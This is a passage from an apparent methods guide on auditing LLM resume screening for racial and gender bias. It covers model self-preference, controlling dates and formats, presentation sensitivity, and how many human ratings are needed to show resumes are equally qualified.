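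Much of what looks like self-preference is therefore a preference that the models share. Pagan and colleagues trace both self-preference and the shared preference to style, including how readable a letter is and how closely its content matches the job advertisement. The shared preference was stronger without the CV. Letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash then gained 0.45 points on average, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, lost 0.53.

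A resume contains more hard facts than a cover letter, so these numbers may overstate the effect on resumes. Even so, in the worst combination of writers, about two of 25 strong candidates lost their places to weaker ones because of who wrote the letters.

### How self-preference upsets a match

If one generator writes every resume in a comparison, its style helps or hurts all the candidates about equally. Style can favor some candidates over others when their resumes come from different sources.

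Suppose an auditor has a model reword a copy of a real resume, then asks the same model to choose between the two. Human raters may find them equally good. If the model picks its own version 67% to 82% of the time, and that version always has the White name, the audit will appear to show a large racial preference even if the model ignores names.

Rotating the names removes the false result, but it also makes a real name effect look smaller. In the earlier example, the name raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 57.4% when the resumes are equal. If the model picks its own wording 67% of the time, the candidate's average chance across the rotation falls to 56.6%, and at 82% it falls to 54.4%. The auditor can avoid this by having the generator reword both copies, so that neither candidate has the human original.

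Labels can cause a similar problem. Pagan and colleagues cite work by Saraf and colleagues in which a tag naming a model as the writer shifted preferences by up to 50%, regardless of who wrote the text. The prompt should therefore leave out file names and other traces of the generator.

### Crossing generators with evaluators

Castleman and colleagues guarded against such effects by generating resumes with both Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and testing each model on both sets. Neither model necessarily did better on its own resumes. The figures for pairs that differ by one qualification show why using two generators is more informative than using one.

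| Evaluating model | Correct on pairs written by Claude | Correct on pairs written by Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 88% |

Someone who tested only Gemini would see it do 6 points better on its own resumes and might suspect favouritism. But Claude also did 6 points better on Gemini's resumes. Averaging each model's advantage on its own text gives

½ × [(87 − 93) + (88 − 82)] = 0

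The pairs Claude wrote were simply harder, for both models. The same calculation gives zero for pairs that differ by two or three qualifications.

This result doesn't contradict the findings on self-preference, because it measures how often a model identifies the better of two resumes, and the study attributes both resumes in each pair to the same generator. A model that favored its own writing would favor both resumes in a pair it wrote, so its accuracy wouldn't necessarily change. To detect self-preference, an auditor has to compare resumes from two generators for equally qualified candidates, either side by side or by scoring them separately and comparing the averages.

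The choice of generator affected other models more. When the candidates differed by two qualifications, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly in 90% of the pairs Gemini wrote and 74% of those Claude wrote. An auditor using only one of these sets would have judged the model quite differently depending on which set it was.

A bias audit works best when all the resumes in each comparison come from one generator and the whole audit is repeated with another. Mixing generators within a comparison brings back differences in style. Using a generator from a company whose models aren't under test avoids self-preference in the narrow sense, but the shared tastes that Pagan and colleagues found would still distort a mixed set. If the gap between White and Black names is about the same whichever model wrote the resumes, the auditor can be more confident that the gap doesn't depend on one model's prose.

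Repeating the audit with another generator's resumes takes few model requests but many human ratings, because people have to rate each generator's resumes separately. Wilson and colleagues used ChatGPT-4o to write every candidate's work history, so no candidate had an advantage from the model's style, but the experiment can't show whether another model's histories would have led to the same choices.

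### How realistic the resumes need to be

Generated resumes can be well matched and still differ from the ones employers receive. Castleman and colleagues repeated their accuracy test on anonymized real resumes from a Reddit forum where people post them for advice. On these, the models identified the better candidate 9 percentage points less often on average, and unjustified ties rose by 10 points. Llama 3.3 70B fell from 72% correct to 43%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. The ranking of the models stayed broadly the same, so generated resumes seem better suited to comparing models than to predicting how any one will perform in use.

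A model that has trouble telling real resumes apart might give more weight to a name, which would increase the measured name effect, or it might declare more ties, which would reduce it. Only a name-swap audit on real resumes can determine which happens.

Generated resumes may also be too good. The campaign group Privacy International tested two AI recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?* in July 2026. Generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones, even though the AI-written CVs lacked obvious information. If a screening model gives nearly every generated resume a top score, a name can't raise the score further, and the audit may miss a bias that would affect ordinary applicants. A short trial run shows whether the scores bunch at the top. If they do, the auditor can ask for resumes from weaker candidates.

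Real resumes are probably becoming more like generated ones. Most job seekers now report using AI tools to prepare their applications, according to a survey that Pagan and colleagues cite, so it is no longer unusual for a screening system to receive a resume in a language model's prose.

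## Neutral dates and a common format

Two work histories from the same generator can describe equally qualified candidates but differ in ways the auditor didn't intend. One candidate may have spent six years in a job and another eighteen months, or one resume may have four bullet points per job and another only two. Auditors can make such details the same for everyone, remove them, or vary them so that no group benefits.

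### What a reader can infer from dates

Start and end dates show how much experience a candidate has, which an employer has good reason to consider. A degree from 1999 also suggests that the candidate was born around 1977. A missing year between two jobs could mean unemployment, illness or caring for a small child. Four employers in three years looks like job-hopping, and a programmer whose last coding job ended in 2015 may have out-of-date skills.

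Age causes the most trouble because it is itself a protected trait. Keita and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of hiring experiments that found discrimination against older candidates to be at least as severe as discrimination against ethnic minorities. Some auditors deliberately use dates as a demographic cue. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) includes each applicant's graduation year in its prompts, and the researchers altered one profile, with a degree from 1999, to suggest an older white man. An auditor who leaves graduation years in a race audit may be signaling age by accident.

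### How models react to age, gaps and experience

Walsh reports that in the study by Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues, the resumes ChatGPT wrote also gave women more recent graduation dates than men. According to Stanford (2025), older men got the highest scores even when their resumes started from the same information as women's. But the older men's resumes probably also described longer careers.

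Models often mention experience when they explain their decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) had seven models decide whether to interview candidates, using 1,336 pairs of resumes and job descriptions. In one check, 150 of 200 explanations mentioned seniority. In another, a third of the explanations mentioned years of experience in the industry. The team was looking for biases that models don't mention, so it dropped both factors without measuring their full effect.

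More experience doesn't always help an applicant. *Thought Branches* (2025) examines a model's written reasoning about applicants for an IT job, sentence by sentence. Sentences describing a candidate as overqualified were among those that pushed the model most strongly towards rejection.

There is less evidence on gaps. All ten models in *BiasLab* (2026) gave answers favouring the view that people with employment gaps perform as well as people without them, but such answers are a poor predictor of how a model treats a resume. In an older experiment, described in NYU Tandon's *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring*, researchers added wording about time away from work for parental duties, which affected how at least one model matched resumes to job categories. That wording gave the reason for the gap, so the result may not apply to gaps that show only in the dates.

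A model's answers to direct questions about age can also change from one occasion to the next. Blackham (2026), in *Over 45 and looking for a job?*, asked ChatGPT which age group a technology employer should hire, and it suggested people aged 21 to 45. Some months later, the answer was "30s–50s".

The most useful numbers for an auditor come from Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, although they didn't test dates. They gave 29 models candidate profiles for 177 occupations and expressed every qualification as a number, so they could compare the effect of race or gender with that of education. Models trained to follow instructions chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, about the same advantage as an extra year of education. They chose Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, about the same advantage as eight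 extra months of education.

If the effect an auditor hopes to measure is smaller than the effect of an extra year of education, an accidental difference of a year or two in work experience could easily hide it or be mistaken for it. This comparison is rough, since a year in a job is not the same as a year in school.

The same models also gave women and Black candidates more credit for work experience than they gave men and White candidates. Dates can therefore affect the result even in a name-swap audit, where every group has the same dates. An audit whose candidates all have ten years of experience might find a different gap between groups from one whose candidates all have two.

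### How Wilson and colleagues handled dates

Wilson and colleagues prompted ChatGPT-4o for up to three past jobs with exact start and end dates, but didn't specify how long each job should last, so it could have given one candidate far more experience than another. Before anyone rated the work histories, the team replaced the generated dates with random ones so that each job lasted between one and two years. They also put the content of every history in the same order.

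This limited the differences in experience but didn't remove them. A candidate with three jobs could have three to six years of experience. If the team picked each job's length uniformly at random between one and two years, the most and least experienced of the eight candidates for an occupation would differ by about 1.4 years on average.

The people who rated the histories said they had used the dates to judge quality, so the team deleted the dates before the main experiment. The team also told participants that it had redacted or altered some details to protect candidates' privacy, which explained the missing dates.

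The resumes in the experiment differed from the versions that people had rated. The team chose four histories for each occupation because they received similar ratings when dates were included, but the experiment used them without dates. The paper doesn't report a second round of ratings.

Suppose readers would give one history 4.2 out of 5 for its content and another 3.8. The first happens to get short date spans, which lower its score by 0.2 points, and the second gets long ones, which raise its score by 0.2. Both then score 4.0 and look perfectly matched, even though they would be 0.4 points apart without dates. The team may also have made the opposite error by rejecting a history that matched the others well in everything except its dates.

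Deleting the dates may still have made the four histories more alike, since it removed something that raters had used to tell them apart, but confirming this would take new ratings. Any remaining mismatch would add noise rather than favour one race, provided the team assigned names without regard to the work history. A second round of ratings would have been cheap. The team paid the 42 participants in the first round $7.00 each, or $294 before any fees.

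### Four ways to treat dates

| Treatment | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| The same spans for everyone | Removes differences in experience, gaps and implied age | Fine for one resume at a time, but identical dates look odd side by side |
| Random spans of one to two years | Leaves differences of up to a year per job | Looks natural, although every candidate changes jobs often |
| Durations only, such as "18 months" | Hides age, gaps and how recent the work is, but experience is equal only if the durations are | Unusual, but the reader can still see how much experience there is |
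| No dates | Removes everything a reader could learn from dates | Rare in real applications, and the reader may guess |

When a model scores one resume at a time, the simplest choice is to give every candidate the same date ranges. This gives the model the information a real resume would contain and keeps it equal across candidates. When the model sees several candidates together, the auditor can shift each person's dates by a month or two while keeping the length of each job the same.

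Random date spans are harder to justify in a matched set of four resumes, because one candidate may get the longest career by chance. An auditor who wants varied dates can rotate them among the work histories. This multiplies the number of resumes, which matters little when a model is reading them.

Removing dates gives the most control, but it may change the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that when a profile contained no work experience, models penalised women, Black candidates and disabled candidates further. They compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions, and attributed to it an extra penalty of roughly 6% for women, 5% for Black candidates and 7% for disabled candidates. A resume without dates still lists the jobs, so the effect should be weaker, if it occurs at all. But a model with less information about a candidate may rely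 more on the name.

A reader can also guess age from the name. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs*, tested six models with 117 American names and 30 occupations. The models favoured older-sounding names for senior roles and linked younger-sounding names to jobs that young people tend to do. Gary, one of the White names that Wilson and colleagues used, probably makes many Americans think of an older man. Deleting dates from the resume doesn't prevent that guess, and it removes the information that could have corrected it.

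Some hiring software does not use dates. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (2025) describes a recruitment system whose AI matching ignores the length and continuity of employment. Undated resumes would be a fair test of that system's matching, but not of the recruiter who reads the full resume afterwards.

### How much presentation can change a decision

Researchers have tested the effect of format and wording more directly than the effect of dates. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (September 2026) uses 102 fictional candidates, with two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified candidates for each of 17 occupations.

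The researchers used five versions of each candidate's resume. The original used bullet points. A second version added redundant summary sentences, a third turned the bullets into paragraphs, and a fourth had more polished, AI-style prose. The fifth imitated the jumbled text that results when software extracts text from a file. Automatic checks compared the facts in each version with the candidate's record, and 505 of the 510 resumes passed.

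Six open models then scored every resume separately. The researchers compared the scores of each pair of candidates for the same job, first in the original format and then with both resumes in each of the other formats. Depending on the model, between 28.5% and 45.6% of the decisions changed. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored the stronger candidate higher in 78.1% of the pairs where one was better, but 29.6% of its decisions also changed.

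For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the study breaks the changes down by type:

| Change to both resumes | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|
| Disorder from text extraction | 47.2% |
| AI-polished prose | 40.4% |
| Paragraphs instead of bullets | 38.0% |
| Redundant summary sentences | 25.2% |

This order may not hold for other models. Qwen2.5-7B was not reliably better at picking the stronger candidate than software that only matches keywords.

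The overall rates also make the problem look worse than it is. The study counts a decision as changed whenever the result differs, so a narrow win that becomes a tie counts as much as a win that becomes a loss. In about a fifth of the original pairs, the two candidates were equally competent, so it hardly matters which of them scores higher. The models were also small, with at most about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may change their decisions less often.

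Even so, many decisions changed when both candidates in each comparison switched format together. A common format therefore prevents one candidate from having a better layout than another, but it doesn't guarantee that the layout affects all candidates equally.

Retrieval systems can be just as sensitive. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) used four embedding models to rank resumes against 154 job postings. They then replaced the line breaks in the top-ranked resumes for each posting with spaces, leaving the words unchanged, and checked how many dropped off the shortlist. With Mistral's embedding model, 72.76% of the top five fell off the shortlist.

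Averaged over all four models and shortlists of 5, 10 and 100, the spacing change removed 27.98% of the generated resumes and 15.35% of those from a public collection. The researchers suggest that the change affected the generated resumes more because they were more neatly structured. Typing errors also had an effect, though usually a smaller one than spacing. The researchers had replaced only ten characters per resume with characters from neighbouring keys.

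They also replaced names with others from the same group, such as one White woman's name with another. This removed resumes from the shortlist about as often as changing the race or gender did. An auditor who counted only the candidates dropped after a change from a White to a Black name could mistake a general sensitivity to small edits for racial bias.

If the spacing is equally bad on everyone's resume, this kind of instability can make some candidates lose their places without hurting one group more than another. It becomes a confound when the format differs by group. For example, one assistant might prepare the resumes with White names in a word processor while another pastes the rest in as plain text. With Mistral's model, that could produce a large gap between groups even without racial bias.

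### What to standardise

Auditors can set most of the format in the generator's prompt. Wilson and colleagues asked for a single section, called "Work Experience", with no more than three jobs. A stricter prompt would also set the number of bullet points per job and a range for their length. Software can then put every resume into one template, with the same headings in the same order, and save them all as the same file type.

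Length is the hardest feature to equalise. Lengthening a short resume requires either new facts, which change the candidate's qualifications, or repetition, which changed a quarter of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions. It is easier to request the right length at the start and discard resumes that miss it.

Employer names and addresses also need attention. Public resumes often name well-known employers, whose reputation could help a candidate. In the collection that Keita and colleagues used, "Company Name" replaced the employers in all but one resume. Addresses can matter even more. In one test by Arcuschin and colleagues, candidates with an address in the job's city got interviews 20 percentage points more often than those with an address in a distant country. The largest unmentioned race or gender effect the team found in hiring was about 5 points.

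Here is an invented resume for an usher before standardising:

```
PROFILE
Friendly team player who loves live events!

JOBS
Ticket clerk, Majestic Cinemas (06/2021 - present)
- Sold and checked tickets for 400 guests a night
- Balanced the cash drawer
- Trained four new clerks
- Employee of the Month, twice

Barista, Corner Cup, 2018-19
Made drinks, took payments, cleaned the seating area.

Parking attendant, Dane County Fair, summer 2012
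- Directed cars

EDUCATION
High school diploma, 2011
```

And after:

```
WORK EXPERIENCE
Ticket clerk, cinema
- Sold and checked tickets for evening shows
- Balanced the cash drawer at closing

Barista, coffee shop
- Made drinks and took payments
- Cleaned the seating area

Parking attendant, county fair
- Directed drivers to free spaces
- Answered visitors' questions
```

A reader in 2026 could work out from the first version, but not the second, that the candidate is about 33, lists no job for most of the years from 2012 to 2018, and has another gap of well over a year before the cinema job.

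But the second version also omits the four trained clerks and the two awards, which were good evidence of ability, and adds a duty to the parking job. Standardising a resume can change how qualified the candidate looks, so auditors should finish it before people rate the resumes. If they do it afterwards, they have the same problem that Wilson and colleagues had with dates.

### What uniform resumes cost

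Real applicants choose their own headings, write too much or too little, and upload files that software reads badly. A model might treat names differently when the rest of the document is messy, and an audit that uses only tidy, uniform resumes couldn't detect this.

How much this matters depends on the system. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), software called a resume parser masks personal information and puts each resume into a standard format before any model processes it. Uniform resumes are reasonably close to the input in that system, but much less like the folder of PDFs a manager might upload to a chatbot.

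Critics of uniform resumes can also argue that a fair comparison doesn't need a fixed format. If the auditor varies the format at random, no group gets the better layout on average, just as no group got the better resumes in Bertrand and Mullainathan's field experiment. Using many formats also makes the result less likely to depend on a quirk of a single template.

This is a good argument for tests of a model, and an auditor with only a few resumes can rotate the formats. With four work histories, three formats and names from four groups, producing every combination takes 48 resumes instead of the 16 needed for one format, which adds little to the cost. The auditor can then check whether the gap between groups is similar in all three formats. If it appears in only one, a general claim about the model would be premature.

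When a model compares candidates side by side, all the resumes in one prompt should have the same format, and the format should change only between prompts. Otherwise, a much better layout could hide the effect of the name, just as a much stronger resume can.

Experiments on people leave less room for varied layouts. Each participant in the study by Wilson and colleagues made only four decisions, so one plain format was the safer choice. Different layouts would have given participants another reason to choose a candidate, unrelated to race or the AI recommendation.

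## Having people rate the resumes

Work histories from the same generator, with the same length and template, can still describe candidates of different quality, because one candidate's past jobs may suit the vacancy better or sound more demanding than another's. Before adding demographic cues, an auditor can look for such differences by asking people to read the histories and rate how qualified each candidate seems.

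Wilson and colleagues used people's ratings of resumes to choose the four candidates for each job in their experiment. They describe the resumes as validated by human raters, and their claim that the candidates were equally qualified depends on those ratings.

### How the raters worked

The team recruited 42 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, to rate 128 work histories. There were eight histories for each of 16 occupations, and none indicated race or gender. The raters read a job description and one work history at a time, then used a slider to rate how qualified the candidate was from 1 to 5.

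Each person rated 16 histories, four randomly chosen from each of four randomly chosen occupations. A strong candidate can make the next one look weak, so the team arranged the order as a balanced Latin square. Within each person's session, a history from each occupation came directly after one from every other occupation once. This spreads the effect evenly over occupations, though not over individual histories.

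Raters had to spend at least 30 seconds on each candidate. After every fourth candidate, they had to pick from four options the occupation they had just been judging. Two people got this wrong and the team excluded them. The question catches people who click through without noticing the job, but a rater could answer it correctly without reading the work history.

The instructions suggested about two minutes per candidate, but the whole study took 16 minutes on average, so raters spent less than a minute on each. That is fast, but participants in the main experiment had only about a minute for each qualified candidate.

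Few of the raters were recruiters. Four of the 42 (9.5%) reported a great deal of experience in hiring or managing people, 23 a small amount, and 15 (35.7%) none.

### From ratings to a matched set

The 40 remaining raters gave 640 ratings, and the team analyzed 624 because some data were missing. Comparing average ratings would treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not be how people use the scale. It would also favor a history that happened to get generous raters.

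The team used an ordinal regression instead, which treats the ratings as ordered categories and estimates how generous each rater is. For work history *x*, rater *r* and each scale point *k* from 1 to 4, the model is

log [ P(rating above *k*) / P(rating of *k* or lower) ] = *B*(*x*) + *u*(*r*) − *θ*(*k*)

Here *B*(*x*) stands for the quality of the history, *u*(*r*) for the rater's generosity, and *θ*(*k*) for how hard it is to get a rating above *k*. To compare two histories, the team calculated an odds ratio:

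OR = exp(|*B*(*x*) − *B*(*y*)|)

An odds ratio of 1 means no difference. With a ratio of 2, the better history has twice the odds of a higher rating. A rater with a 50% chance of giving the weaker history a 4 or a 5 then has a 67% chance of giving the better one a 4 or a 5.

There are 70 ways to choose four histories out of eight, and each set of four contains six pairs. The team added up the six odds ratios for each set and kept the set with the smallest total. A perfectly matched set would have a total of 6, because each odds ratio would be 1.

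Suppose four histories have *B* values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Their six odds ratios add up to 8.04, an average of 1.34. If the last value were 1.5 instead, the total would be 15.53 and the average 2.59. A single history far from the others raises the average a lot, so the search tends to exclude it. The four chosen histories are always next to each other when all eight are ranked by quality, but they aren't necessarily the middle four and could be the four best.

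### What the ratings showed

Twelve of the 16 occupations had an average odds ratio of 2 or less, which the team counted as a weak difference. Three had a moderate difference, and one, home health aides, had a strong one. The last column of this table converts some of the averages into chances, starting from a history with a 50% chance of getting a 4 or a 5.

| Occupation | Average odds ratio | The other history's chance of a 4 or a 5 |
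|---|---|---|
| Nurse practitioner (closest match) | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sales associate | 1.58 | 61% |
| Talent agent | 2.02 | 67% |
| Textile presser | 2.14 | 68% |
| Computer systems analyst | 2.71 | 73% |
| Home health aide | 4.37 | 81% |

An average can hide a pair that is much less evenly matched. If the four home health aides were evenly spaced in quality, the best one's odds of a higher rating would be about ten times the worst one's. Part of that gap could be due to having so few ratings, because a history that gets only 5s has no upper limit on its estimated quality. Either way, this set was the best available from the eight histories, and it would have been sensible to generate and rate more.

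The average rating was 3.95, with a standard deviation of 0.99. This is surprisingly high, since the prompt described the applicant as "lacking some of the relevant experience". ChatGPT-4o may have made the candidates stronger than the team asked for, or the raters may have been lenient.

High ratings make resumes look more closely matched than they are. A very good candidate and an outstanding one may both get a 5, and the data won't show the difference. Ordinal regression can't recover it, because the raters had no way to express it. It would help to add more points at the top of the scale, or to ask raters which of two candidates they would rather interview. Choosing between candidates is also closer to what participants in the main experiment had to do.

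### How much five ratings can prove

On average, each history received 4.875 ratings. The uncertainty in the difference between two average ratings, as a 95% interval, is roughly

±1.96 × 0.99 × √(2 / 4.875) = ±1.24

So even if two histories had the same average, the true difference between them could plausibly be as large as 1.2 points, on a scale that is four points wide. This calculation leaves out the adjustment for generous raters, which would narrow the interval somewhat. It also uses a formula meant for larger samples, which makes the interval narrower than it should be.

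Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen resumes may still differ "in small ways". Their ratings can't rule out differences that are considerably larger.

Choosing the closest four makes the problem worse. A set can look closely matched because the candidates are equally good or because errors in their ratings happened to cancel the differences, and the search selects for both. Suppose the true quality of the histories and the error in their average ratings each have a standard deviation of 0.45 points. The best and worst of the eight would then differ by about 1.3 points. Picking the middle four would reduce this gap to about 0.4 with perfect ratings, but only to about 0.7 with five ratings per history.

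The same caution applies to the odds ratios. By a rough calculation, if all eight histories for a job were equally good, the closest four would still have an average odds ratio of about 1.4 by chance. Eleven of the 16 occupations had averages between 1.16 and 1.60. This is mildly reassuring about the collection as a whole, because large differences in quality would have pushed the ratios higher. But it is weak evidence about any particular job. The nurse practitioner histories may be better matched than the sales associate histories, or the difference in their ratios may be due to chance.

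### "No significant difference" is a weak claim

Many researchers would instead have run a significance test on the ratings and called the resumes matched if it found no significant difference. Sassenhagen and Alday (2016), in *A common misapplication of statistical inference*, looked for this practice in a journal of language research. They found 86 articles that reported known properties of their words or participants, such as word frequency. Of these, 58 ran significance tests on those properties, and 47 of the 58 treated a non-significant result as proof of a match.

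A small study can easily miss a real difference between resumes, so an auditor who collects fewer ratings is more likely to conclude that they match. With five ratings per resume, a test at the 5% level would detect a true half-point difference about 12% of the time and a full-point difference roughly a third of the time.

Sassenhagen and Alday recommend instead choosing materials by the size of the differences and including any remaining difference in the final analysis. Wilson and colleagues did choose their resumes by the size of the differences. They also write that their main analysis includes a random effect for each resume, which would account for some resumes being more popular than others. But the formula they give has random effects only for the participant and the occupation.

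Part of the criticism doesn't apply to resumes. The frequencies of the words in an experiment are known exactly, so there is nothing to infer and a significance test is pointless. But an auditor has to estimate a resume's quality from a sample of raters, and needs some way to express the uncertainty in that estimate. A statistical test is reasonable here, provided it tests for the right thing.

### Testing for equality

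The right method is an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is smaller than a limit set in advance. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure, which is to run two one-sided tests. For a limit of half a point, the first tests the hypothesis that resume A is better by half a point or more, and the second tests the hypothesis that B is. If the auditor can reject both hypotheses, they can treat the resumes as equal for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5.

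No pair in the rating study could have passed an equivalence test. With about five ratings per resume, the 90% interval for the difference between two average ratings extends about one point in either direction, so it would cross the limits even if the averages were identical. Wilson and colleagues called their method "similar to an equivalence test", but they didn't set a limit because they were looking for the most similar resumes available, not testing whether any two were equal.

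The number of ratings needed per resume is approximately

*n* = 2(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

where *d* is the limit divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. For a 5% error rate, *z*₁ is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of confirming equality when the resumes really are equal, *z*₂ is 1.282. The standard deviation was 0.99, so *d* is 0.5 / 0.99 = 0.505, and

*n* = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / 0.505² ≈ 67.2

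The auditor therefore needs about 68 ratings per resume, 14 times as many as the team collected.

This figure treats the five-point scale as evenly spaced, assumes that different people rate the two resumes, and covers only one pair. Confirming all six pairs in a set of four would take roughly 100 ratings per resume. The formula also assumes that the true difference is zero. If one resume is actually 0.2 points better, a harmless difference, the auditor needs about 135 ratings per resume.

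An auditor needs considerably fewer raters if the same people rate both resumes, because a generous rater then raises both scores rather than just one. If a rater's scores for two histories have a correlation of 0.5, about 34 raters are enough for a pair. In the study by Wilson and colleagues, each rater saw only half of the histories for an occupation, so any two histories had about two raters in common.

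The best use of money is probably to rate in two rounds. The first round picks the four closest histories, as the team did, and in the second, new people rate only those four. The rating errors that helped a history get chosen won't recur in the second round, so the new ratings fairly measure how closely the four match. The second-round raters should also see the resumes exactly as the audit will use them, with any dates already removed.

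Here is what each plan would cost at the team's rate of $7.00 for 16 ratings, before fees.

| Plan | Ratings per resume | Raters | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study as the team ran it | 4.9 | 42 | $294 |
| All 128 histories, different raters for each | 68 | 544 | $3,808 |
| All 128 histories, each rater scoring all eight for two jobs | 34 | 272 | $1,904 |
| Second round only, each rater scoring the final four for four jobs | 34 | 136 | $952 |

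The plans with 34 ratings have enough power for each pair taken separately, but not for all six at once.

### How close is close enough

The half-point limit is arbitrary, and an auditor should be able to defend it. One way is to estimate how often a rater would favor the better resume. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.99, and the true difference between two resumes is half a point. Leaving ties aside, a randomly chosen rater would score the better resume higher about 64% of the time. That is close to the 60:40 split that, with rotation, has almost no effect on the measured influence of a name.

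The same conversion makes the original study look better. Given the ratings, two histories with equal averages could plausibly differ by about 1.2 points at most, which corresponds to a split of 80:20. With rotation, a name effect of 7.4 percentage points between equal resumes would still come out at 4.8 at that split. A seriously damaging split of 95:5 would require a difference of about 2.3 points.

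So five ratings per resume are fairly good evidence that the candidates aren't very unequal, but poor evidence that they are equal. Evidence against large differences is most of what researchers need for an experiment on people that rotates or randomizes the names. It isn't enough to support the stronger claim that equally qualified candidates received different treatment.

The main experiment could also provide a better check than the rating study did. The team dropped any decision in which a participant chose the unqualified candidate, so in the remaining decisions participants chose three of the four qualified candidates. If the work histories in a set are perfectly matched, each should be chosen 75% of the time. The 1,526 usable decisions, about 95 per occupation, are enough to estimate each history's rate to within about 9 percentage points. The team has published its data, so anyone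 could calculate these rates if the records identify the work histories.

### Who should do the rating

People often disagree when they rate resumes. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* (2025), three experienced annotators judged whether each of 61 candidates matched a job. All three agreed on 41% of the candidates, compared with the 25% expected if they had tossed coins. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.167. It fell to 0.122 when the annotators could also choose a middle category.

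Training makes a large difference. Vaishampayan, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM-Based Resume Matching*, had eight students rate 736 real resumes, with four students rating each one. The researchers first interviewed three industry experts and used their answers to define a scale from 1, "vastly not meeting minimum requirements", to 5, "vastly exceeding minimum requirements". The students rated work experience, skills, education and certifications separately, and met to agree on how to apply the scale to each job. Their agreement, measured by average kappa, was 0.79. The three experts then rated 60 of the resumes, and the correlations between their scores and the students' ranged from 0.87 to 0.95.

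The two kappas aren't directly comparable because the tasks and candidates differed. It's also unclear how much of the higher figure reflects better judgment. Raters who have agreed that a resume missing a certificate gets a 3 will all give it a 3, whether or not recruiters would.

The choice of raters should depend on what the ratings are for. Wilson and colleagues wanted to know how resumes would look to the participants in their main experiment, who were untrained people on Prolific. Other untrained Prolific users were therefore a good choice of raters, and the team made sure that nobody took part in both the rating and the experiment. An auditor who wants to say that a model treated equally qualified nurse practitioners differently has more reason to ask people who hire nurse practitioners. Four raters can't provide that kind of occupation-specific experience for 16 occupations, even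 if they have done a great deal of hiring.

People should rate the resumes before names are added, so that the names can't influence the scores. Vaishampayan and colleagues had people rate unaltered resumes, and the average scores for the work experience of Asian and White applicants differed by 0.77 standard deviations. In GPT-4's scores, the gap was 0.33. The applicants' experience may have differed, or the raters may have reacted to names, and we can't tell which from these data.

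### Other ways to check a match

In *Can AI Judge You?*, 15 experts in fields such as education, law and healthcare compared baseline resumes with edited versions that lacked one required qualification or had one extra preferred qualification. The experts' average agreement with the intended order was 81%, and they agreed with it in 79.6% of the 186 individual judgments.

This task was easier than spotting a difference unaided, because the baseline was always on the left and the researchers had highlighted the edits. Even so, in a fifth of the judgments the experts saw no difference or preferred the resume that was supposed to be weaker. They may have been right, since one missing skill may not matter much to somebody who knows the job. But the exercise only tested whether experts preferred the resume that was meant to be stronger, so it provides no evidence that two different resumes were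 equally qualified.

Experiments on people have long used pretests that are better suited to checking whether resumes are equally qualified. In one laboratory experiment on bias against mothers, students compared two applicants for a marketing job. Beforehand, the researchers had 60 other students rate versions of both resumes that gave no sign of parenthood. These students scored the applicants from 1 to 7 on eight traits, such as capable and efficient, and said which applicant was more qualified. The researchers found no significant differences.

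That conclusion has the weakness described above, but having 60 people rate both resumes provides a lot of information. If each person's two scores had a correlation of 0.5, an equivalence test could have ruled out differences of about 0.4 standard deviations. The researchers also used rotation, switching which resume belonged to the parent.

Some auditors use no outside raters. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* defines equality by a list of qualifications, and the researchers read a sample of the pairs themselves. The paper argues that human ratings are a poor standard for judging a model, because people also make bad hiring decisions and have biases. This is a good objection to using recruiters' scores as the correct answers, but it is weaker when raters see no demographic cues and only judge whether two candidates seem about equally good.

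Researchers who inspect the resumes themselves can also miss that one version sounds better, because they know the two are meant to be equivalent and are checking for errors such as a missing skill. A rater who doesn't know the study's design is more likely to notice the difference.

Software can check the facts with even less effort. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* counts two candidates at the same level as equal only if they match exactly on required skills, relevant tasks and years of experience. The program applies this rule consistently to any number of resumes, but it doesn't measure how impressive a task description is.

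An audit that uses identical work histories may still need people to rate whatever the auditor adds to the resumes. Keita and colleagues added phrases such as "technical lead" to the male versions of their resumes and "people manager" to the female versions. They took the wording from lists written by a language model and didn't test it on human raters. Some employers might well regard a technical lead and a people manager as differently qualified.

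### Where people and models disagree

All of these checks test whether resumes seem equal to people or list equal qualifications, but the audit examines a model, which may rate their quality differently.

Vaishampayan and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rate the same 736 resumes that their students rated. The table shows how closely the two sets of scores agreed. A correlation of 1 means the scores rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 means they were unrelated.

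| What they rated | Correlation | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Work experience | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Education | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Skills | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| Certifications | 0.34 | 0.04 |

The researchers then read the explanations wherever the scores differed by two points or more. Most often, people and GPT-4 had used different criteria. When a job required no certifications and the candidate had none, people gave a 3 because the candidate met the requirement, while GPT-4 gave a 1.

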